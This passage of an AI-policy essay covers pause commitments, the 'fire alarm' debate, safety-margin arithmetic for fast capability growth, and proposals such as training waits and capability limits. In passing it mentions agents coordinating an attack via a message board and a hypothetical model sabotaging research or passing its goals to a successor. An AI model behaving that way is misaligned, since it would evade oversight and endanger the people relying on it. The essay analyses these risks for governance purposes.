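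A harmless outcome doesn't show whether the precaution was foolish, just as a safe shuttle flight didn't show that the O-rings were fine. Waiting nine months for a text generator did society very little harm, but OpenAI lost some credibility. Other companies could see that a developer gets mocked for a false alarm, and they had less reason to fear criticism for staying silent about a danger that never appeared.

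### Anthropic's dropped promise

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't make them adequately safe. It dropped this promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while competitors kept going. The argument is that if the most careful company stops, less careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer study the most advanced models. The rewritten policy also requires regular risk reports and published plans for improving safety. METR could make specific criticisms of those reports, which it could not do with a promise about the future.

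Critics reply that competition was the reason for having a promise, since a company that is comfortably ahead hardly needs one to make it pause. The AI policy newsletter Transformer called its account "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR told TIME he worried about a frog-boiling effect, in which danger rises slowly with no single moment that causes alarm.

Painter's worry is close to Vaughan's. Anthropic had already relaxed its testing schedule and replaced its promise about ASL-4 warning signs. Each change had a defence, and February's was better than most. But someone who compares each version only with the previous one will miss how far the policy has moved since 2023.

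In November, Anthropic delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks, although no written rule seems to have forced it to. This complicates the criticism, because it shows that the company was still willing to give something up after dropping the promise. It also weakens Kaplan's argument, since Anthropic evidently saw some value in slowing down unilaterally.

The delay doesn't show what Anthropic would do if it were behind. It was short, smaller experiments continued, and the leadership chose the timing. Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince it. Anthropic also has a standing reason to stay ahead, because Amodei believes that leading the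 field gives it more influence over other companies, though he acknowledges that this also speeds up the race.

His proposal for legal speed limits is at least consistent with the February decision. If the problem with pausing is that competitors continue, a rule that binds everyone would solve it. Until there is such a law, outsiders have to rely on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders, which the original promise was meant to avoid.

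### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

Even people who notice a danger may do nothing because nobody else seems worried. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky based a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, on this idea, starting from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did so when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. When three real participants sat together, five of the eight groups failed to react, even once the smoke made them cough.

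Yudkowsky argues that each person hides their worry while checking whether the others look worried. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that AI would never provide a clear signal that it was time to work on safety. Every impressive result could be explained away, for example by saying that Go was easier than people had thought. Experts would keep judging the distance to human-level AI by how hard their own work felt. He pointed out that in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was 50 years away. People who waited for a clear signal would start working on safety too late to do much.

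He also expected heads of major AI research groups to keep publicly dismissing fears of extinction until almost the end. That prediction looks wrong. Alarm had become respectable, at least in public statements, by May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of researchers also signed, including Hinton and Bengio.

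Action was harder to secure. Two months earlier, an open letter had asked every lab to pause training of models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, and no leading lab agreed. By 2026 researchers' alarm was much more specific, and many employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", though some did so anonymously. Yudkowsky was right that no sign would convince everyone, as neither LeCun nor Zuckerberg joined the calls for a slowdown.

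The events of 2023 and 2026 suggest that he put too much weight on a single unmistakable event. The public statements worked a little like an alarm, because each signatory could see that respected colleagues were worried too. Katja Grace, another AI safety researcher, argued in a 2021 reply that people often act on shared dangers without an alarm, and that ordinary conversation can make concern acceptable. Her account seems closer to what happened, though concern has spread much faster than agreement on what to do about it.

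In his essay, Yudkowsky also proposed a bleaker "law of continued failure", under which an organisation incompetent enough to ignore one serious warning won't suddenly respond well to the next. NASA's second accident supports this law, but OpenAI's faster reaction in September is evidence against a strict version of it.

### Who has measured safety culture at AI companies?

No AI company appears to have published an independent survey of its staff's safety culture. Published assessments mostly examine policies and documents. For its July 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 33 indicators from public material and a company questionnaire, and independent experts graded seven developers. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

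A grade like this can show whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy, but not whether an employee who used it would suffer for it. Interviews come closer to showing this. Severin Field's 25 interviews in 2025 showed differences in what company researchers and academics felt able to discuss, but he asked about automated research rather than how any one company handles safety. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI mostly examined the agents' behaviour rather than the staff's.

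A staff survey wouldn't settle the matter either. After Columbia, NASA hired a contractor to survey its culture, and only 40% of employees responded. Vaughan adds that insiders may not notice habits they all share. She recommends that outsiders also spend enough time in an organisation to attend meetings, read documents and have ordinary conversations.

METR's embedded team at Anthropic has some of the access needed to study the staff in this way, but its job is to assess risks from AI, and nobody has announced that it will do such a study. NASA's experience also shows how a culture study can go wrong. The agency was trying to fix its obsession with deadlines, but it gave bidders only weeks to submit proposals and wanted data on cultural change within six months and a transformed culture within three years.

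### Signs that a change will last

The most useful sign is how a company responds to a warning when nobody has been hurt, because almost any company will act after an attack makes the news. OpenAI requires staff to pause an activity if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. If it published how many alerts it received and how often staff paused, that would be good evidence. A company with many alerts and no pauses would either have very poor monitors or be ignoring their alerts.

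A safety team's funding and authority matter more than its name, as NASA's safety office showed. Outsiders should ask who sets the budget of an AI company's safety team, who can overrule the team, and whether the company reports every case in which the team is overruled.

It also takes time to tell whether a change has lasted. NASA cut its safety staff when things were going well, so Anthropic's transfer of engineers to safety work will be better evidence of a lasting change if they are still doing it after two years without a serious incident. Rules can weaken gradually, through steps that each look harmless, so a company that raises a danger threshold should also report whether its latest model would have crossed the old one.

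A company that has learned from an incident should also re-examine risks it had accepted. After the Columbia accident, NASA created an engineering centre to review recurring faults that engineers had declared safe, going back to the start of the shuttle programme. OpenAI could similarly review the alerts its staff dismissed before July 2026.

Finally, a company can write down its conditions for resuming work. OpenAI said after its September pause that it would restart once it was confident in its safeguards, which left the decision entirely to its own judgement. Anthropic's delayed training run could begin as early as January 2027. If Anthropic publishes the security and alignment tests it wants to pass before then, and waits longer if it fails them, the delay will be much better evidence of lasting change than if it starts on schedule.

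## How can a safety plan allow for progress faster than forecast?

A company that needs a year to build a safeguard has to start at least a year before the danger arrives. To know when to start, it has to estimate how fast AI is improving, and such estimates have often been too low. A good plan should therefore still work if progress is much faster than the company expects.

### How much time is left?

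Some measures of AI ability, such as the time horizon, have grown by doubling at fairly regular intervals. If the doubling time is D days, the level after t days is the present level times 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to the dangerous level and solving for t gives

t = D · log2(threshold ÷ present level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left, so the formula multiplies that number by the length of each doubling.

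Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 2 hours, a company considers 16 hours dangerous, and the safeguard takes 365 days to build. The time horizon has to double three times to reach the dangerous level. METR's January estimates of the doubling time were 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. For 2019 to 2025, it found a doubling time of about seven months, which is close to 207 days.

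| Doubling time | Days until the horizon reaches 16 hours | When the safeguard is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 621 | 256 days early |
| 131 days | 393 | 28 days early |
| 89 days | 267 | 98 days late |

The same plan leaves plenty of time at the slowest rate but fails at the fastest, because the horizon has grown to about 34 hours by the time the late safeguard is ready. Raising the danger threshold to 32 hours would not help much, since it adds only one doubling, or 89 days.

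### How large should the safety margin be?

A company can start work before its models are dangerous, at some lower level of ability. The safety margin is the ratio between the dangerous level and that starting level. It has to cover the time needed to build the safeguard and also the time between tests, because a model might pass the starting level the day after a test and go unnoticed until the next one. If B is the building time and T is the time between tests, the margin must be at least

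M = 2^((B + T) / D)

With 365 days of building and 90 days between tests, the company needs 455 days.

| Doubling time | Margin needed | Horizon at which to start building |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 4.6-fold | 3.5 hours |
| 131 days | 11-fold | 1 hour 26 minutes |
| 89 days | 35-fold | 28 minutes |

At the slowest rate, the company in the example could wait a while longer, but at the fastest, it should have begun when its best model could do only half-hour tasks. Most of its staff would probably have thought that far too early.

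### Why real thresholds are less tidy

These calculations assume that the doubling time stays the same. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, three doublings take 320 days. The safeguard is then 45 days late instead of 28 days early.

Progress could speed up much more sharply if AI takes over AI research. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* estimates that software improvements have driven about half of recent AI progress, and that full automation might make them come ten times as fast. If the other half stayed at its old pace, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast. An 89-day doubling would take about 16 days, and all three doublings would take seven weeks. The presentation also lists bottlenecks that might prevent this, such as experiments that need a lot of computing power, but treats none of them as decisive.

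The present level is uncertain too. In January, METR raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55% using a new set of tasks. At an 89-day doubling time, that correction removes 56 days from the schedule. If either the present level or the threshold is wrong by a factor of two, the company can lose a full doubling time, or 89 days.

New models also arrive one at a time. If a company trains one every six months and horizons double every 89 days, each model has about four times the horizon of the last. If the company's best model manages 5 hours, the next could manage 20, and the company could test only unfinished versions of the new model in between. The margin should therefore be larger than the biggest jump the company thinks one training run could produce.

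Most real thresholds aren't measured in hours. A company might promise extra safeguards once a model can help a novice build a biological weapon, and nobody knows what time horizon that corresponds to, if any. The 365-day figure could also be wrong. Projects often run late, but AI might help people build safeguards faster. If AI progresses at the fastest rate, the company would have to do its safety work about 1.4 times as fast as planned to be ready on time.

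### Preparing for a fast result

Doing most of the work in advance reduces the margin a company needs much more than testing more often does. If the company does all but the last 90 days of work on the safeguard before a test shows that it should finish it, the margin it needs at an 89-day doubling time falls from 35-fold to about fourfold. Without this early work, testing every 30 days instead of every 90 would cut the margin only to 22-fold.

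Some of the early work will be wasted, because nobody knows exactly what a future danger will look like. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, accepts that premature rules could be badly designed and slow progress, but warns that a mature science of AI risk could take decades. He recommends that companies adopt rough safeguards early and keep revising them, much as they do with their products. Safeguards can still fail if nobody switches them on, as happened with OpenAI's monitoring software before the Hugging Face attack.

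Companies can also decide in advance what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with a promise to delay the model if they aren't. People who disagree about whether a danger is close can still agree on what to do if it comes. Such a rule is also easier to set fairly before a finished product is waiting for release.

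A company should set the trigger below the dangerous level by at least the safety margin, or it will find out too late that a model is dangerous. It will therefore sometimes hold back a harmless model. A bigger problem is that the company can change its own rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI wrote an exception into its rules from the start. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that OpenAI's 2025 framework says it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

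A trigger can also go out of date. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that legal rules based on features such as training compute can become outdated quickly. A model's abilities increasingly depend on the software around it and the computing power used to run it, and a training compute threshold covers neither. They would prefer the law to regulate large AI developers as companies. Triggers based on test results avoid some of this problem, but they depend on the quality of the tests.

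Planning for the average forecast is risky even when the forecast is good. Suppose the company thinks all three doubling times in the example are equally likely. Their average is 142 days, which would give the company 427 days and leave the safeguard ready two months early, but there is a one-in-three chance that it will be 98 days late. The company could avoid this delay by planning for the 89-day rate, but if progress turned out to be slow, the safeguard would sit unused for about 350 days.

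Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. Early preparation pays if

p · L > C

where p is the chance that the safeguard would otherwise be late, L is the damage if it is, and C is the extra cost of preparing early. If starting early costs $20 million and being late would cost $1 billion, it makes sense whenever the chance of being late is above 2%. The weak point is p, because forecasters' ranges have often been too narrow. A company that prepares for the fastest tenth of its own forecast will probably be surprised more than one time in ten.

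Writing down predictions takes little effort and helps the company notice this sooner. Suppose the company expects a doubling every 131 days and trains a new model 90 days after the 2-hour one. It should predict a horizon of about 3.2 hours. If the model reaches 4 hours, the doubling took only 90 days, and at that rate the threshold is 180 days away instead of the expected 303. Without a written prediction, 4 hours might just look like a good result. One model is weak evidence of a new trend, but a good reason to test again and speed up work on the safeguard.

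Making predictions takes little more than staff time. They don't help if they are so broad that no result could contradict them, and they can't cover abilities nobody has thought of. A company also has to act on them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies may need explicit plans for what to do if a training run produces a more capable model than expected, and internal rules that make staff follow those plans.

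Incident reports can reveal what the tests missed, such as the ability of hundreds of agents to organise an attack, and they let companies learn from each other's mistakes. But reporting can expose security flaws and invite lawsuits, so companies have reasons to report as little as possible. A rule that covers only serious incidents would also leave out most near misses. When OpenAI's staff first saw an agent using a message board in May 2026, the incident might not have counted as serious, but a report would have been most useful then.

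### Slowing progress down

All of these measures take the speed of AI progress as given, but companies and governments could also try to reduce it. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next large training run and began experimenting with a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, the company can use the model for safety work but not for research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

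The wait sets research back by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make their work 20% faster, a 14-day wait sets them back about two days and a 90-day wait 15 days. If it would make their work five times as fast, the delays are 11 and 72 days. The rule therefore slows research most when AI is speeding up its own development the most. AI Futures Project makes the same point about a stricter version, in which companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little reason to object, because if they are right, the rule will slow research only a little.

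Waiting also gives people time to study a model before it can influence its successor. A model with bad intentions might sabotage the research or train the next model to share its goals. Two weeks is very little time to study a model, since METR needs at least a week or two just to measure its time horizon. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks even Amodei's proposed legal waits are "too fast" and would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026).

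Those legal waiting periods are one of five principles Amodei wants Congress to adopt. The details below come from NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile commentary.

| Principle | What frontier companies would have to do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and publicly disclose serious incidents |
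| Testing and auditing | Let government agencies or licensed testers check for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control; the government could block training or release |
| Embedded evaluators | Give evaluators access like an employee's, as banks do for their supervisors |
| Speed limit | Wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors; an agency could make the wait much longer |
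| Pacing the frontier | Meet the safety and security requirements that an agency sets for each level of ability before training or using a model that reaches it |

The last principle would protect best against surprises. A waiting period gives a set number of days, which may not be enough, whereas a company that has to stop at a threshold must wait until its safeguards are ready, however quickly it got there. In the example with an 89-day doubling time, the company would wait 98 days. The rule can still fail if the agency doesn't notice that a model has crossed the threshold, or if one training run goes far past it.

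In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the plan but doubts that the first three principles are strong enough. The leading companies already test their models, and a company could write a risk report that met the law without revealing much. He says Anthropic has written one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate policy of its own. He agrees with Amodei that obeying the new law shouldn't exempt a careless company from liability.

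Another way to slow progress is to limit the computing power that companies spend on it. AI Futures Project suggests that companies could be required to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. They would also have to publish the safety research, so a company that disguised capabilities work as safety research would pay for the work and share the results with its competitors.

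The group acknowledges that fixed shares like these have a serious weakness, because they gain most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, when it is least valuable. The group would prefer a limit on risk itself, such as a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe, with outside assessors estimating each company's risk. That limit is far higher than in aviation, where American regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. But the group thinks even 1% might be very hard to achieve while AI is rapidly improving itself, and the assessors' estimates would be difficult to check.

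### Altman and Brockman's limits

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his principles, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first would cap how much smarter than people AI can become, though society could raise the cap as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require companies to show that their safeguards are good enough before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

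Their reason for the first limit is that even an AI with exactly the right goals might be beyond human control if people couldn't understand what it was doing. This limit goes further than most safety rules, which allow any level of ability as long as the safeguards work. Altman admitted in a post that it was "not a natural position for me to be excited about" (reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

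They want to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which is another way of expressing a model's loss:

perplexity = e^L

A model with a perplexity of 7 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between seven equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. If the loss L falls from 2.0 to 1.9, perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 6.7. Perplexity is precise and hard to saturate, but it misses the same things as the loss. Altman and Brockman would use other tests alongside it, and they think the first threshold should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

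OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised a similar possibility, with an agreed limit on how much frontier AI could improve each year and an international agency that could inspect the largest projects. The 2026 proposal has a clearer measure but is vaguer about who would enforce it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical developer's newsletter Tech Trenches, notes that the proposal includes no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Without a threshold, a company can't work out how close it is to the limit, so it can't yet build the proposal into its schedule.

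### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection to waiting is that other companies will carry on. The leading American companies are so close together that one waiting 60 to 90 days alone could lose much of its lead. A law requiring every frontier company to wait would largely solve this problem within the United States. Amodei also compares AI with aviation and medicines, where one careless company can endanger the public even if all the others are careful.

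*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) points out that American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months. But it thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. It also argues that racing ahead with poor security could let Chinese spies steal the most advanced models almost immediately. If these rough estimates are right, the United States could delay for a few months without losing its lead, but it couldn't pause indefinitely.

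A longer slowdown would need China's agreement, and the early signs were poor. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September appeal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run Global Times called the appeal a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have since agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but does not limit development.

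Amodei also wants to slow American companies while keeping advanced chips from China. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a mathematical model of a two-player race that casts doubt on this combination. In the model, a trailing country stops trying to overtake a cautious leader when it becomes more worried about catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence of danger with China may matter more than export controls. But a simple model can't settle the question, and chip controls might still provide extra time.

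Regulators could also make mistakes or serve the interests of the companies they regulate. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He argues that leading companies would help write the rules and could easily afford to follow them, unlike newer competitors. The economist George Stigler argued decades ago that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

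Anthropic's lobbying makes this objection harder to dismiss. In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to stop a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. Anthropic soon said it would revise that part, and Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI doubts that Anthropic will support a strong bill. He suggests testing this by writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether the company backs it.

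Simple rules are harder to abuse. A government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, but a limit on computing power would apply equally to every frontier company. Letting states pass stronger laws would help if the federal regulator became too lenient. Neither protection would satisfy Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who think regulators can't reliably tell which models will become dangerous and worry that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and ban superintelligent AI permanently.

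Too many false alarms could also make people ignore the next warning. Some experts are already dismissive. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train" about self-improvement. False alarms are unavoidable if companies take precautions early. If a company acts whenever it sees a 10% chance of serious danger, and its estimates are accurate, nine out of ten precautions will prove unnecessary. It should say this at the start and publish each estimate, so that people can judge its record over many warnings. Precautions would also damage trust less if they ended on a fixed date unless new evidence justified extending them.

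Delay could also let people die of diseases that better AI might cure. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's access to more advanced AI would save a million lives. Delaying it by 90 days would then lead to about 250,000 more deaths. But preventing even a 0.003% chance of a disaster that killed everyone would save about as many lives on average. That arithmetic would also justify waiting for decades, so it shouldn't be the whole argument. The main disagreement is over whether a particular delay would make AI safer. If nobody improves the safeguards during a pause, just as many people die because of the delay, and there is very little benefit.

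A slowdown would also mean giving up less than it first appears. 80,000 Hours points out that people could keep using today's models in the meantime, and that they have barely begun to find out what these models can do for science and medicine.

Finally, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company is obeying the rules. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run, and nobody has published a record showing that it keeps to the 14-day wait. The company did tell investors in its October share prospectus about a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches considers this decent evidence that something was delayed, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

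A limit on the speed of progress would be even harder to enforce. Satellites can count missiles, but from outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Even METR, after 11 weeks at Anthropic, could not measure the speed precisely. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. If the legal limit were 1.5, a company could probably find a reasonable analysis that put it under the limit. Outsiders would find such a dispute almost impossible to judge, because Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence.

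Lawmakers can partly avoid this problem by choosing rules that are easier to check. Evaluators inside a company could compare the date a model finished training with records of which research projects used it. They would still have to decide what counts as safety work, but they wouldn't need to publish research secrets. METR's embedded team at Anthropic may already be able to check the 14-day wait this way and publish what it finds.
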